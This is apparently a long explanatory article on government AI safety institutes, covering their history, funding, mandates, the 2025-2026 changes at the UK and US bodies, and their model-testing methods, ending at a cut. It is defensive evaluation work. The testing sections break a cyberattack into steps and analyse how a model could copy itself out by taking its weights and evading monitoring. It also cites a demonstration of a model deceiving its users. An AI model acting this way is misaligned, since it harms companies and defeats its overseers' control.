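# What AI safety institutes do to reduce risk, and how it differs from the public debate

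## What an AI safety institute is and where the idea came from

An AI safety institute is a specialised body, usually part of a government, that tests advanced artificial intelligence (AI) for dangers and works on ways to reduce them. It tests models, which are programs that learn from very large amounts of data, such as the one behind a chatbot. Staff try to find out what a new model can do, often before the public gets it, and whether it could escape its operators' control or help someone carry out a cyberattack. They also fund research, write guidance and brief ministers. The United Kingdom and the United States announced the first two institutes in November 2023, and about ten governments now have one or something like it. Some have since changed their names, including the British one, which became the AI Security Institute in February 2025.

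### Features and functions

The usual description of an AI safety institute comes from *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024). The paper compared the "first wave", the British, American and Japanese institutes, and found that they shared a few features. All three were part of government. The UK institute belonged to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, the American one to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, and the Japanese one to an agency under the economy ministry. They were technical bodies that dealt with the safety of advanced AI and left the rest of AI policy to other departments. None had regulatory powers, so they could not fine a developer or block a release.

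One reason to put such a body inside government is that some tests require sensitive knowledge. To test whether a model helps someone make a chemical weapon, the testers need to know how to make one. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) argued that only governments can run tests that draw on such knowledge. This founding paper also said that companies were doing most of the testing of their own leading models, and that no outsider could verify the results.

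There were also reasons not to give the institutes regulatory power. Araujo and colleagues think its absence kept them small, quick and out of political fights, and made it easier for them to work with companies. But it also left them dependent on the companies' goodwill. Critics they cite fear that officials who work so closely with companies will oversee them badly, and that voluntary testing will reduce support for legislation. Araujo and colleagues partly agree, saying that an agency with both expertise and regulatory power might write sounder rules. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a paper on detecting loss of control over AI, adds that each institute is limited to one country's jurisdiction, while the gaps in enforcement cross borders.

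Araujo and colleagues identify three functions of the institutes: research, standards and cooperation. Research means finding out how to measure and reduce the risks. Standards work turns the findings into procedures that companies and other governments can follow. An early American example is draft guidance on keeping people from misusing powerful models. Cooperation means working with companies, academics and foreign governments. Testing is part of all three, so Araujo and colleagues treat it as the core activity rather than a fourth function.

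*AI Safety Institutes* (Variengien and Martinet, 2024) gives a slightly different list: evaluation, basic research and the exchange of information. The UK government initially divided the work the same way. The Japanese institute fits the first list better than this one, because it announced that it would do no research and development of its own and planned to adopt tests that its partners had developed.

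The European Union's AI Office fits the definition least well. It has a safety unit, tests general-purpose models and represents the EU in the institutes' international network, but it is also a regulator. Variengien and Martinet note that it can request information from model providers and apply sanctions to enforce the EU's AI Act. Araujo and colleagues therefore left it out of the first wave and treated it as a contemporary with a broader and stronger mandate. France is also a looser fit, because its government gave innovation more weight than safety. In China, several organisations have formed an AI safety network, but in 2024 Araujo and colleagues could find little government involvement in it and no public news of its work.

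### From research groups to government testers

The worry is much older than the institutes. In 1965 the mathematician and former Bletchley Park codebreaker I. J. Good predicted an "ultra-intelligent machine" that would set off an "intelligence explosion" and be the last invention humans ever made. He thought human survival depended on building it.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the oldest research body in this field, began with a similar hope. By its own account, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Brian and Sabine Atkins founded it in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, to speed up progress towards smarter-than-human AI. Within three years, Yudkowsky had concluded that such a machine's goals might not match human values, and the group began working on that problem instead. It took its current name in 2013 and spent the next five years largely on the underlying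 mathematics.

Two British universities took up the subject in the meantime. Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005, bringing together philosophers, mathematicians, economists and computer scientists to study large questions about the human future. On 25 November 2012 the University of Cambridge published a proposal by the philosopher Huw Price, the astronomer Martin Rees and the software engineer Jaan Tallinn for what became the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER). The announcement, CSER's *Humanity's last invention and our uncertain future*, opens with Good's 1965 paper but is less optimistic. The new centre would study whether technologies such as AI and biotechnology might cause human extinction.

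Much of this was theory, and for most of those years there was no general-purpose chatbot to test. The Oxford institute closed on 16 April 2024, after the philosophy faculty froze its hiring and declined to renew its staff's contracts. According to its farewell page, AI companies, government agencies and nonprofits now pursue topics that once had a precarious place in one philosophy department. This is a founder's view of the legacy, but the dates fit, since the UK's AI safety institute was five months old when the Oxford institute closed.

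Independent evaluators are organisations outside government that test models they did not build. They appeared just before the institutes. METR started as ARC Evals, a team inside the nonprofit Alignment Research Center. It counts 2023 as its first full year of work, and in December of that year it announced its new name and its separation from the center. Apollo Research (2024), which looks for models that deceive the people using them, dates its own beginning to May 2023. In January 2026 it described its move to a public benefit corporation, a type of company with a stated public purpose besides profit, so it no longer fits the nonprofit label that most accounts give these groups.

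At almost the same time, in April 2023, the UK government announced a Foundation Model Taskforce with an initial £100 million. Ian Hogarth became its chair that June and recalled in the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024) that the whole department then employed one AI researcher. The government renamed the team the Frontier AI Taskforce in September 2023 and made it the AI Safety Institute that November. By May 2024 it had more than 30 technical researchers.

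That last change came with the first global summit on AI safety, which the UK held on 1 and 2 November 2023 at Bletchley Park, where Good had worked. Twenty-eight countries, including China and the United States, signed a declaration. Eleven countries and the leading companies also agreed to work together on safety testing. Apollo Research had prepared a demonstration for the summit in which a language model under pressure strategically deceived the people it was working for.

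In her foreword to the institute's founding paper, the technology secretary Michelle Donelan quoted Good on taking science fiction seriously. The paper gave the institute the mission of minimising "surprise to the UK and humanity" from sudden advances in AI. Donelan wanted the discussion to move away from "the speculative and philosophical" and closer to experiment. The older research groups had raised the concerns, and the evaluators had begun to show that some of them could be tested. The state added money, security clearances and a better chance of persuading companies to give access.

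METR's list of its own work includes pre-release evaluations of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and Claude Opus 5.5 in September. This counts against the claim in *Signals in the Noise* that the UK institute has a level of access to unreleased models that no other independent body has achieved.

Other governments followed quickly. Japan opened its institute in February 2024, and the EU opened its AI Office at about the same time. Singapore gave the role to an existing centre. CFG's *The AI Safety Institute Network* dates that centre to June 2022 and the French centre to July 2024. Canada and later Australia also set up institutes. At a second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, governments agreed to form an international network, which first met that November. According to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven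 forward* (2025), the network has ten members, including Kenya and South Korea, and the UK coordinates it.

### The basic terms

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time. For example, the model behind a leading company's paid chatbot can draft a letter to a landlord, explain a blood test and repair a spreadsheet, although nobody built it specifically for any of those jobs. Companies usually keep such models on their own computers and sell access. The developer of an open-weight model instead publishes its weights, the numbers set during training, for anyone to download. People can then run or retrain the model on their own computers, even offline, and the developer cannot take it back.

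An agent is a model with tools and permission to work through many steps by itself. If someone asks about a weekend in Lisbon, a chatbot lists flights, while an agent picks one, fills in the passenger's details and pays. In its 2024 report, the AI Security Institute expected agents to change the kind of risk. Until then, the main concern had been that models would hand out dangerous knowledge, like an uncensored search engine, whereas agents might carry out parts of a crime.

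Capability evaluations measure what a model can do, whether or not it would do so in ordinary use. Similarly, a driving examiner who asks for a parallel park learns whether the candidate can do it, but not how they will drive next month. Unlike a driving examiner, the UK institute does not issue licences. In *Our First Year*, a 2024 review, Ilott and Leung, then the institute's director and chief technology officer, insisted that its tests are not "government safety certificates".

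A safeguard is a measure meant to stop people from misusing a model. For example, a chatbot may decline to explain how to make a poison. Misalignment occurs when a model pursues aims or takes actions that its developer or user did not intend. This can happen even when nobody attacks the system or asks for anything harmful. For example, an assistant told to get the number of unread emails down to zero might delete them all. Research on preventing misalignment is called alignment, which the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development* (2025) describes as making AI behave as designed.

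### Where the harm comes from

These terms cover three sources of harm. The first is misuse, where a person sets out to do damage and a model helps, for instance with a cyberattack or a chemical weapon. The second is a model that acts against the intentions of the people in charge of it. Examples range from the emptied inbox to the case that worries some experts most, in which humans permanently lose control of a very capable system. The third is harm to society that involves no attacker or malfunction and that no single user or model causes. For example, if convincing fake pictures become easy to make, people may stop believing real ones.

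The three sources of risk also need different remedies. Training a model to refuse harmful requests more reliably makes misuse harder, but it does little about a model that deceives its own operators, and neither refusals nor alignment research will restore trust in photographs. The Bletchley declaration put misuse and problems of control first and named cybersecurity and biotechnology as particular concerns. The UK's founding paper covered all three sources and listed effects on society among its four priorities for testing.

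The words "safety" and "security" are not used consistently. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) uses "safety" for protection against unintended harm, as when an architect makes sure a building can withstand a storm, and "security" for protection against deliberate attack. Misuse often involves both. A user who tricks a chatbot into giving dangerous instructions acts deliberately, but succeeds only because the safeguard was weak. The UK's founding paper used "safety" more broadly, to mean preventing any harm from AI, deliberate or accidental. An institute's name is therefore a poor guide to its work. The AI Security Institute, for example, runs one of the larger funds for alignment research.

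### The public debate

Most people learn about AI safety from the public debate rather than from institutes' test results, which they never read. The debate includes news coverage, open letters, campaigns, opinion polls and forecasts by well-known people about where AI will lead. In May 2023, for example, hundreds of professors and the heads of major AI companies signed a statement on the risk of human extinction from AI, published by the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit.

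People and organisations move between this debate and the technical work. MIRI shifted much of its effort from research to public communication in 2023, and now campaigns for a halt to AI development until the alignment problem is solved. The BBC and Bloomberg covered Apollo Research's demonstration for the Bletchley summit. Governments also take part in both. A British and Canadian statement of October 2026, printed in The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain*, notes that Canada's prime minister had signed a public Call for Control of Frontier AI Models at the United Nations in September. It then discusses security standards, the sharing of sensitive reports and evaluation methods.

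### The order of the work

The second half of that statement is closer to an institute's ordinary work, which follows a rough order. A government first decides what the institute is for, what it may spend and whom it answers to. The staff then choose which risks to study and negotiate access to the models. In the UK, access still depends on voluntary agreements. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* (2026) reported in October that the institute was testing Google's Gemini 4 Argon under these agreements.

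Testers then measure what a model can do, how well its safeguards hold and how it behaves when acting on its own. They also have to keep the tests from doing damage. For example, an agent being tested on hacking must not reach a real network. The UK institute evaluated 16 models in its first year. If the results expose a weakness, an institute can develop a protection or pay others to look for one. By February 2026, the AI Security Institute and its partners had put together £27 million for alignment research and chosen 60 projects. Finally, institutes share their methods. In 2024 the UK institute released its testing software, Inspect, for free, and within months other governments and some of the leading AI developers were using it.

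## Setting the mandate, the budget and the place in government

A government that wants an AI safety institute first has to decide where to put it. The parent body usually controls the institute's budget and appoints its head, and it can decide what the institute may publish. The UK built a unit inside a ministry. The United States put its centre in a standards body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Department of Commerce. The EU AI Office is part of a regulator, the European Commission. Japan set up a hub to coordinate several ministries, and Singapore, Canada and France built on existing research centres.

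### Where governments have put their institutes

A unit in a ministry can hire its own specialists, arrange security clearances for them and take results straight to ministers. The UK's AI Security Institute says its founders designed it "like a startup in the government". Transformer's July 2026 article *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* judges that the UK institute has more influence than the American one and points to its leaders' ties to the prime minister and the intelligence services. But the ministers of the day can change such a unit's remit or move it without passing a law.

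A standards body offers expertise in measurement and long experience of working with industry. At a House hearing in January 2026, Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, argued that the US centre should concentrate on standards because that is what NIST does well, according to MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI*. The disadvantage is distance from the people who make decisions. The Commerce Department, which houses NIST, also exists to promote economic growth, which could conflict with safety. Transformer reports that some members of Congress have therefore considered moving the centre to another department. One candidate is the Department of Energy, which has national security resources and a supercomputing agreement with AI companies.

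A regulator can demand what other institutes have to request, and a bad test result can have legal consequences. But it may lose companies' trust, because a company has less reason to volunteer information about a weakness to an office that can fine it.

A coordinating hub costs little and involves the ministries that will use the results, but it depends on other people's tests, as the Japanese institute planned to do from the start. A research network can start quickly with scientists already in post, and it keeps some distance from ministers. But few academics hold the clearances needed for work on weapons, and when several bodies share a task, it may be unclear who is responsible for a danger they all missed.

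The table shows the arrangements in early December 2026. "Unknown" means there is no reliable current figure. Some governments announced sums or staffing plans when they launched their institutes, but those may no longer hold.

| Institute | Parent body | Mandate | Latest budget | Staff | Legal powers over developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK | Cabinet Office, since July 2026 | Test advanced models, research protections, inform government | £66m a year, plus £120m announced in October 2026 for an unstated period | About 200, over 100 of them technical | None |
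| United States | NIST, in the Department of Commerce | Evaluate security risks and foreign models, help write voluntary standards | $10m a year; about $15m in 2026 with a loan | Unknown, but less than a third of the UK's | None |
| EU | European Commission | Enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, test models | Unknown | Unknown | Can demand documents, evaluate models, require changes or withdrawal, and fine |
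| Japan | An agency under the economy ministry | Coordinate ministries, adopt and share tests and guidance | Unknown | Unknown | None |
| Singapore | A university research centre | Research on testing and safety | Unknown | Unknown | None known |
| Canada | Innovation ministry | Research, partly through existing national research bodies | Unknown | Unknown | None known |
| France | Prime minister's security secretariat and the economy ministry | Coordinate evaluation by existing state bodies | Unknown | Unknown | None known |
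| South Korea | A state electronics research institute | Research and evaluation | Unknown | Unknown | None known |
| India | The IndiaAI Mission, a government programme | Coordinate research at universities and other partners | Unknown | Unknown | None known |
| Australia | Industry department | Test models and advise government; opened in 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | None known |
| China | No single parent; a network of universities, laboratories and think tanks | Exchange research and represent China abroad | Unknown | Unknown | None known |

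### Reconciling the figures on money and staff

Published figures for the UK institute seem to conflict mainly because they cover different periods. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports £360 million of government money, or about $480 million. The AI Security Institute reports £66 million per financial year. At that rate, £360 million would last about five and a half years, but the institute was less than three years old when the article came out, so the figure is a total for several years and probably includes money promised but not yet paid. Comparing it with one year of American spending would make the gap between the two countries look several times larger than it is.

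Reports of the US centre's annual funding differ because only one counts a loan. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that the centre gets $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the UK institute's budget. Transformer counts about $15 million for 2026 and puts the UK's funding at almost six times that. The extra $5 million is half of a $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, which finances upgrades to government technology. The centre is spreading the loan over two years. The UK's £66 million is about $88 million at the exchange rate The New York Times used. That is nearly nine times the lower US figure and nearly six times the higher one, so the two reports roughly agree on the UK's budget. The $10 million is the better guide to what the centre can expect each year, because the loan is temporary.

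The British lead may be growing. In October 2026, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced an additional £120 million for the institute's testing, research and work on technical standards. The Treasury did not say how many years the money covers, so the new annual budget is not yet clear.

The two staff figures are also compatible. The New York Times counted roughly 100 employees, while the AI Security Institute's June 2026 recruitment notice, *Director AISI*, gives about 200, over 100 of them technical staff. The rest work on policy, operations, delivery and national security. The newspaper probably counted only the technical staff. Transformer reports that the UK institute has more than three times as many staff as the American centre. That would mean the American centre has fewer than about 70 people if the comparison covers all staff, or closer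 to 30 if it covers only technical staff.

Even with more money, an institute faces limits on hiring. The UK institute pays staff other than senior leaders up to £145,000 a year, and The New York Times reports that many gave up multimillion-dollar pay packages at AI companies to work there. Hiring from the companies also creates conflicts of interest. Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, was an early investor in Anthropic and sold his stake after joining.

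### From "safety" to "security" in the UK

The UK government changed the institute's name from "safety" to "security" in February 2025, although OECD's *AI Security Institute (formerly AI Safety Institute, AISI)* (2026) dates the change to January. The OECD entry describes a broader mandate that included AI-enabled cyber threats and other hostile uses of AI, though the founding paper of 2023 had already covered deliberate misuse. The government also narrowed the mandate by announcing that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. This left others to examine, for example, whether a recruitment model treats women unfairly.

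The new name signalled different priorities to the public and the security services, but the institute kept most of its older safety work and did not become a purely cybersecurity body. In mid-2026 it still listed alignment, control and autonomy among its research areas. Control means ways to oversee a model that may be somewhat misaligned, and autonomy includes a model's ability to copy itself or evade control. The institute also still studied effects on society, but more narrowly, looking at how AI might influence people's views and how society can become more resilient. In 2025, the year it was renamed, it published a study that found chatbots can sway political opinions.

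The institute's place in government changed more abruptly. On 22 July 2026 the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, broke up the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) reports that the institute moved to the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister and coordinates the rest of government. It also announces a new AI Taskforce next to the prime minister's office to lead AI strategy.

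Verdict's *The fall of DSIT* gives the argument for the new arrangement, which is that AI strategy is easier to coordinate when it is closer to the centre of power. It also reports that critics fear that without a dedicated technology department, the government will pay less attention to AI safety and responsibility will become unclear. In Raconteur's *Does Burnham’s AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?*, Hogarth warned that civil servants leave when governments reorganise them at random. For an institute whose main asset is scarce technical staff, such departures could matter more than its place in government. The Cabinet Office also now leads the spread of AI through the civil service, so the department responsible for testing AI has a stake in its adoption.

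The leadership changed in the same months. UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* reported that Henry de Zoete, a government adviser who had helped set up the institute, became director as the interim director returned to the intelligence agency GCHQ. The director shares the leadership equally with a chief research officer, who is responsible for the science. At the end of September, Jade Leung stepped down for personal reasons from two full-time jobs, as the institute's chief technology officer and the prime minister's AI adviser. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) announced two new roles for Leung, as the institute's vice-chair and security adviser to the AI Taskforce. Leung therefore still links the institute's testers to the prime minister's office, though less closely than before.

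### The US centre, a mandate without a statute

The American centre has been through more upheaval. It began in November 2023 under an executive order on AI from President Joe Biden. An executive order is a president's instruction to the rest of the government, and a later president can cancel it. Donald Trump cancelled this one within a week of returning to office in January 2025, according to Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand*. The centre survived, but Congress has never formally authorised it.

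On 3 June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). His department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* described the centre as "pro-innovation" and "pro-science". Lutnick complained that others had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. The centre's tasks now included looking for hidden weaknesses in foreign models and opposing what the administration regarded as excessive regulation abroad.

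In practice, less changed than this language suggested. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that the centre had been expected to turn from safety to speeding up AI, but the centre kept testing models, including one from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who wants to establish the centre in law, said in January 2026 that it had kept "many of the same functions" under both presidents.

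In April 2026 Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, became head of the centre. The White House removed Burns four days later, which Transformer attributes partly to the administration's hostility towards Anthropic. Chris Fall took over. In May, without explanation, the Commerce Department deleted a section of its website about the centre's testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI.

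On 2 June Trump signed an executive order that gave an important part of model testing to other agencies. It told the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cybersecurity agency to create a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities. The NSA's director would decide when to share the assessments with developers and researchers. A week later The Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told the centre to pause its public reports on models while the government carried out the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* described a fight inside the White House over who reviews the most powerful models and how much the public sees.

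The halt was not complete. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) is dated 8 July, and NIST (2026) released the findings on 17 July. The centre judged that GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, was probably the most capable open-weight model when it was released. In the same month, the American and British institutes published a joint preliminary assessment of the hacking abilities of another Chinese model, Kimi K3. Neither report shows whether the centre was still free to publish findings about American models, which critics of the halt most wanted to know.

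Members of both parties objected. On 26 June Ted Budd, a Republican senator, wrote to Kratsios and to Sean Cairncross, then the national cyber director (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). Budd accepted that the NSA had valuable expertise and that some threats to national security were serious. But he argued that published results help other researchers and had warned businesses about unsafe Chinese models. He asked the White House to let the centre publish its research "to the extent possible".

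Representative Ro Khanna, a Democrat, wrote to Lutnick on 13 August. By then Fall had resigned after three months, and Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, was also running the centre. The letter, from the Democrats on the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (2026), asked Lutnick to explain the departures, the deleted documents and the blocked reports. Khanna also complained that the centre no longer published findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models, although studying them was one of its tasks under the administration's own AI Action Plan. The letter is inconsistent about Fall's departure, describing it as a resignation in one passage and citing press reports of an ouster by the White House in another.

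In September 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in their official communications. Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'* quotes the order, which gives the new term the same meaning that "artificial intelligence" has in existing law. CAISI therefore took its third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Unlike the 2025 renaming, this one followed from a government-wide rule and brought no new set of tasks. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists much the same duties as before, with the new term in place of the old, including voluntary agreements with developers and unclassified evaluations of "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons.

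### Closer to the White House

In October the administration began to change whom the centre answers to. CNA carried a report from the news site The Information that three senior officials at the centre would move to the White House and report to Kratsios and Cairncross. Six months earlier, Lutnick had invited the two men to help manage the centre. In November ABC News reported, citing two former officials, that the White House had recently asked the centre's officials to report informally to one of its offices. The centre formally remained part of the Commerce Department.

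A White House official defended the plan as a way to fix poor coordination with the Commerce Department. The argument has some merit. The centre had good technical staff but, by Transformer's account, played only a peripheral part in that summer's decisions about new models. Test results are of little use if they reach decision-makers too late or not at all. Supporters also told ABC News that being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money.

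Critics fear that the White House could alter or tone down inconvenient findings, for example to please the technology industry. Close ties to the head of government do not have to lead to this, since the UK institute has them too and continues to publish, although it keeps much of its research private. The American worry rests more on what happened before the new reporting line existed, when the White House removed one director and officials stopped public reports. An informal arrangement also makes it hard for outsiders to tell who approved or rejected a report.

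It also depends heavily on individuals. Cairncross left the White House in November, about six weeks after the plan became public. *Cyber Director Cairncross out as White House resets cyber leadership* (Matishak, 2026) reported that Kirsten Davies, a Pentagon official, would be acting successor. Three days later, *Intelligence chief Jay Clayton to lead White House cyber office* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that Clayton would run the office while Davies sought Senate confirmation. Clayton was already director of national intelligence and the president's coordinator for AI. If the October plan still stands, the head of the intelligence services is now, at least for a time, one of the two people supervising a civilian testing centre.

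The centre is still publishing. By early December NIST had listed new guidance on responding to incidents that occur while companies train and test models. It was also seeking comments, until 22 February 2027, on a draft about measuring uplift, or how much better people do a harmful task with a model than without it. Guidance on methods is useful to other testers, but the public cannot learn from it how a particular model performed.

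### Bills to put the centre into law

Members of Congress have proposed three main ways to establish the centre in law. The oldest is the Future of AI Innovation Act. A Senate committee approved an earlier version in 2024, but it did not become law. MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Senators Revive Bill to Codify Federal AI Standards Center* reported that two Democrats and two Republicans introduced a new version in the Senate on 26 February 2026.

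The most ambitious proposal is the Great American AI Act, which Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released in draft in June 2026. FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* reports that the bill would authorise $100 million a year for the centre from 2027 to 2029, ten times its regular budget. One section would take the centre out of NIST and have it license private organisations to audit AI models. Large developers would have to hire a licensed auditor but would not have to follow its advice. The draft would also stop states from regulating the development of frontier models, a provision most Democrats found too broad. By July the sponsors had not formally introduced the bill and were trying to pass parts of it separately.

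The AI Security and Innovation Act has made the most progress of those parts. The House science committee approved it on 25 June 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill would write the centre's present role into law and raise its authorised funding to $20 million. Some members wanted to add more, but a House rule stopped them from exceeding a ceiling set by the committee that controls spending. The bill also calls for a study of whether the centre should leave NIST and whether it needs more powers. The committee vote is the latest known step. If neither chamber takes the bill further before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

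Obernolte mainly argues that it is unhealthy for each new administration to create its own agency, and that an institute with a long-term mission needs to outlast them. Kratsios also supports a law, but one that keeps the centre focused on standards. The two positions overlap less than they seem to, because a statute that mentions only standards could make model testing harder to defend.

Transformer argues that a law would help to protect the centre from political pressure and attract staff. A law does seem to offer protection against abolition, which would then take another act of Congress. But in 2026, a law that simply described the centre's current work would not by itself have kept Burns in office or released the blocked reports. For that, Congress would have to set rules on dismissing the director and require publication, with exceptions for dangerous details.

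### The powers of the EU AI Office

The EU AI Office already has a legal basis and powers that no American bill under discussion would give the US centre. Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to document how they built a model, among other things. Developers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce serious risks. For the first year, the Commission could not punish a developer who ignored these duties. By the Act's timetable, its enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026.

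The powers formally belong to the Commission, and the AI Office exercises them on its behalf. The office can require a developer to hand over documents and other information. If that is not enough to judge whether the developer is complying, or if a model may pose a serious risk across the EU, the office can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. It can then require the developer to fix a problem, restrict the model or withdraw it from the European market. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

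The Act lets developers release a general-purpose model without the office's approval, so the office is not a licensing authority. Developers also have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance, so the office's strongest powers will matter little for those models until then.

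## Choosing which risks to study and getting access to the models

An institute cannot test for everything people fear from AI, so its staff first have to choose which risks to study. The UK institute (UK AISI) published its criteria in *Our Research Agenda* in May 2025. It gives priority to risks that could cause severe and widespread harm or threaten national security. It also considers whether the most advanced models make a risk much worse, and whether a government-backed research body is best placed to work on a solution. UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, from October 2024, adds that the institute tries not to duplicate work elsewhere.

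These criteria rule out many risks. For example, an app that mistakes a poisonous mushroom for an edible one could kill someone, but more advanced models would probably make fewer such mistakes, and a consumer safety agency could deal with the app. But the criteria have no scores or weights, so applying them takes a lot of judgement.

The institute used them to pick six risk areas. Cyber misuse means using AI to attack computer systems. Dual-use science concerns models whose scientific skill could help someone make a weapon as well as a medicine, and the institute publishes no details of this part of its agenda. Criminal misuse covers other crimes, such as embezzlement. The work on autonomous systems covers models that might take harmful actions without meaningful human oversight. Societal resilience is about what happens when whole sectors depend on AI, for instance if many trading agents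 react to one another and destabilise a market. The last area, human influence, includes manipulation and the emotional bonds people form with chatbots.

### Turning a fear into a test

Nobody can directly test the claim that AI will help criminals break into companies, so the UK institute's researchers begin with a specific scenario. They develop it with the National Cyber Security Centre and other government experts. Before running any tests, they define what a model would have to be able to do in that scenario and how much skill a person would need to get it to do so.

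Suppose the fear is that a criminal with little training will use an AI agent to steal customer records from a medium-sized company. A novice asks vague questions and gets stuck on error messages, so testing with prompts written by an expert would make the model look more useful to novices than it is. The institute suggests taking prompts from recorded conversations with inexperienced users instead. For a well-funded group, testers would put much more work into getting the model to perform at its best.

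The table breaks this example into steps. The steps are illustrative, but the institute either uses each kind of test or planned it in its agenda.

| Step in the attack | What the model must be able to do | A possible test |
|---|---|---|
| Study the company | Find and sort useful facts about its staff and computers | Search tasks on mock websites, with known answers |
| Find a way in | Spot a weakness in the company's software | A "capture the flag" challenge, in which the agent has to find a piece of text hidden in a target computer |
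| Build an attack tool | Write and repair code that exploits the weakness | A programming task in a closed environment, scored on whether the code works |
| Reach the records and copy them | Carry out a long series of actions and recover from mistakes | A cyber range, which is a simulated company network |
| Complete the attack with a novice in charge | Explain, correct and coach | A study comparing novices who have the model with novices who have only internet search |

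A model's poor result in one area of hacking is weak evidence about the others, because the institute has found that performance can vary greatly between areas. But if every way to carry out an attack depends on one step, a model that cannot do that step cannot complete the attack alone, so the institute looks for such bottlenecks. It also splits hard tasks into stages and gives partial credit, so that testers can see a model getting closer to a dangerous ability before the model has it.

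By May 2025 the institute had more than 80 automated cyber tests. These are quick to run but often fail to show the full extent of what a model can do, so specialists in hacking and AI also work with the model directly. In the longer term, the institute aims to decide in advance which results would mean that a model had crossed a danger threshold, because testers might otherwise be tempted to move the threshold after seeing the score.

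Researchers need a different starting point for loss of control, because there may be no criminal whose plan they can follow. The institute adapts methods from the nuclear and aviation industries, including fault tree analysis, which starts with an accident and works backwards to the failures that could cause it, then to the causes of those failures. At each branch, the analyst notes whether any one cause would be enough or several would have to occur together.

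For example, a model might have to both obtain its own weights and avoid the company's monitoring to copy itself out of a company, in which case blocking either would prevent the escape. The institute divides such abilities into smaller ones and tests each, and it built 50 tasks for self-copying alone. The main limitation of a fault tree is that it contains only the failures somebody thought of.

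### Everyday risks

Some institutes also study more ordinary problems. UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work* lists an international joint exercise from July 2025 that tested agents for fraud and leaks of sensitive information as well as cybersecurity. An agent that sends a customer's address to the wrong person does not threaten national security, but this could happen in any country whose businesses use agents. A small institute can test for it using invented customer records, without weapons experts or security clearances, and can share the test freely.

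The UK institute also studies everyday crime, working with the Home Office and the police. In one exercise, researchers asked several models many versions of questions about committing crimes, such as how to embezzle from a company without alerting its auditors. Another model then graded each answer as a refusal, an insubstantial answer or a substantial one. This measured how readily the models complied, but not whether the advice would have worked. In 2026 the institute published a fuller method for measuring how much models help in three complex fraud and cybercrime scenarios. Fraud can meet the "severe and widespread" criterion even if each victim loses little, because AI may let one criminal approach far more people.

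### What testers receive

Once the institute has chosen a risk, it gets models to test through voluntary agreements, which developers can refuse. It signed a new research agreement with Google DeepMind in December 2025 and began a partnership with Microsoft in May 2026 that covers dangerous capabilities, safeguards and effects on society. It also has continuing arrangements with Anthropic and OpenAI. The companies get expert testing that draws on government knowledge, and a chance to fix weaknesses before release.

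Testers usually access a model through a remote connection to the developer's computers. They may get early versions, saved at different points in training, as well as the version the company expects to release. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that surveys AI companies about safety, that it had provided both kinds for outside tests of its o3 model. OpenAI says it has supported independent tests of early versions since the launch of GPT-4.

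The UK institute also asks for a version of the model that the developer has not trained to refuse, and for the ability to turn off filters. If the ordinary model declines to write attack code, a tester cannot tell whether it lacks the ability or was only trained to refuse, and someone may later find a way around the refusals. The institute also wants to train the model further on its own examples and to see the results of the developer's tests. It asks companies to guarantee that they will not log its questions, since a developer who knew them could prepare a model for them.

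Testers rarely learn much about how the company trained the model. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, found no sign that any leading company had given outside evaluators more than an outline of its training data. An outline might list the topics the company left out, but it would not show how much dangerous material had slipped through the filters. Knowing that would help a biologist decide where to probe.

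### How short tests weaken a result

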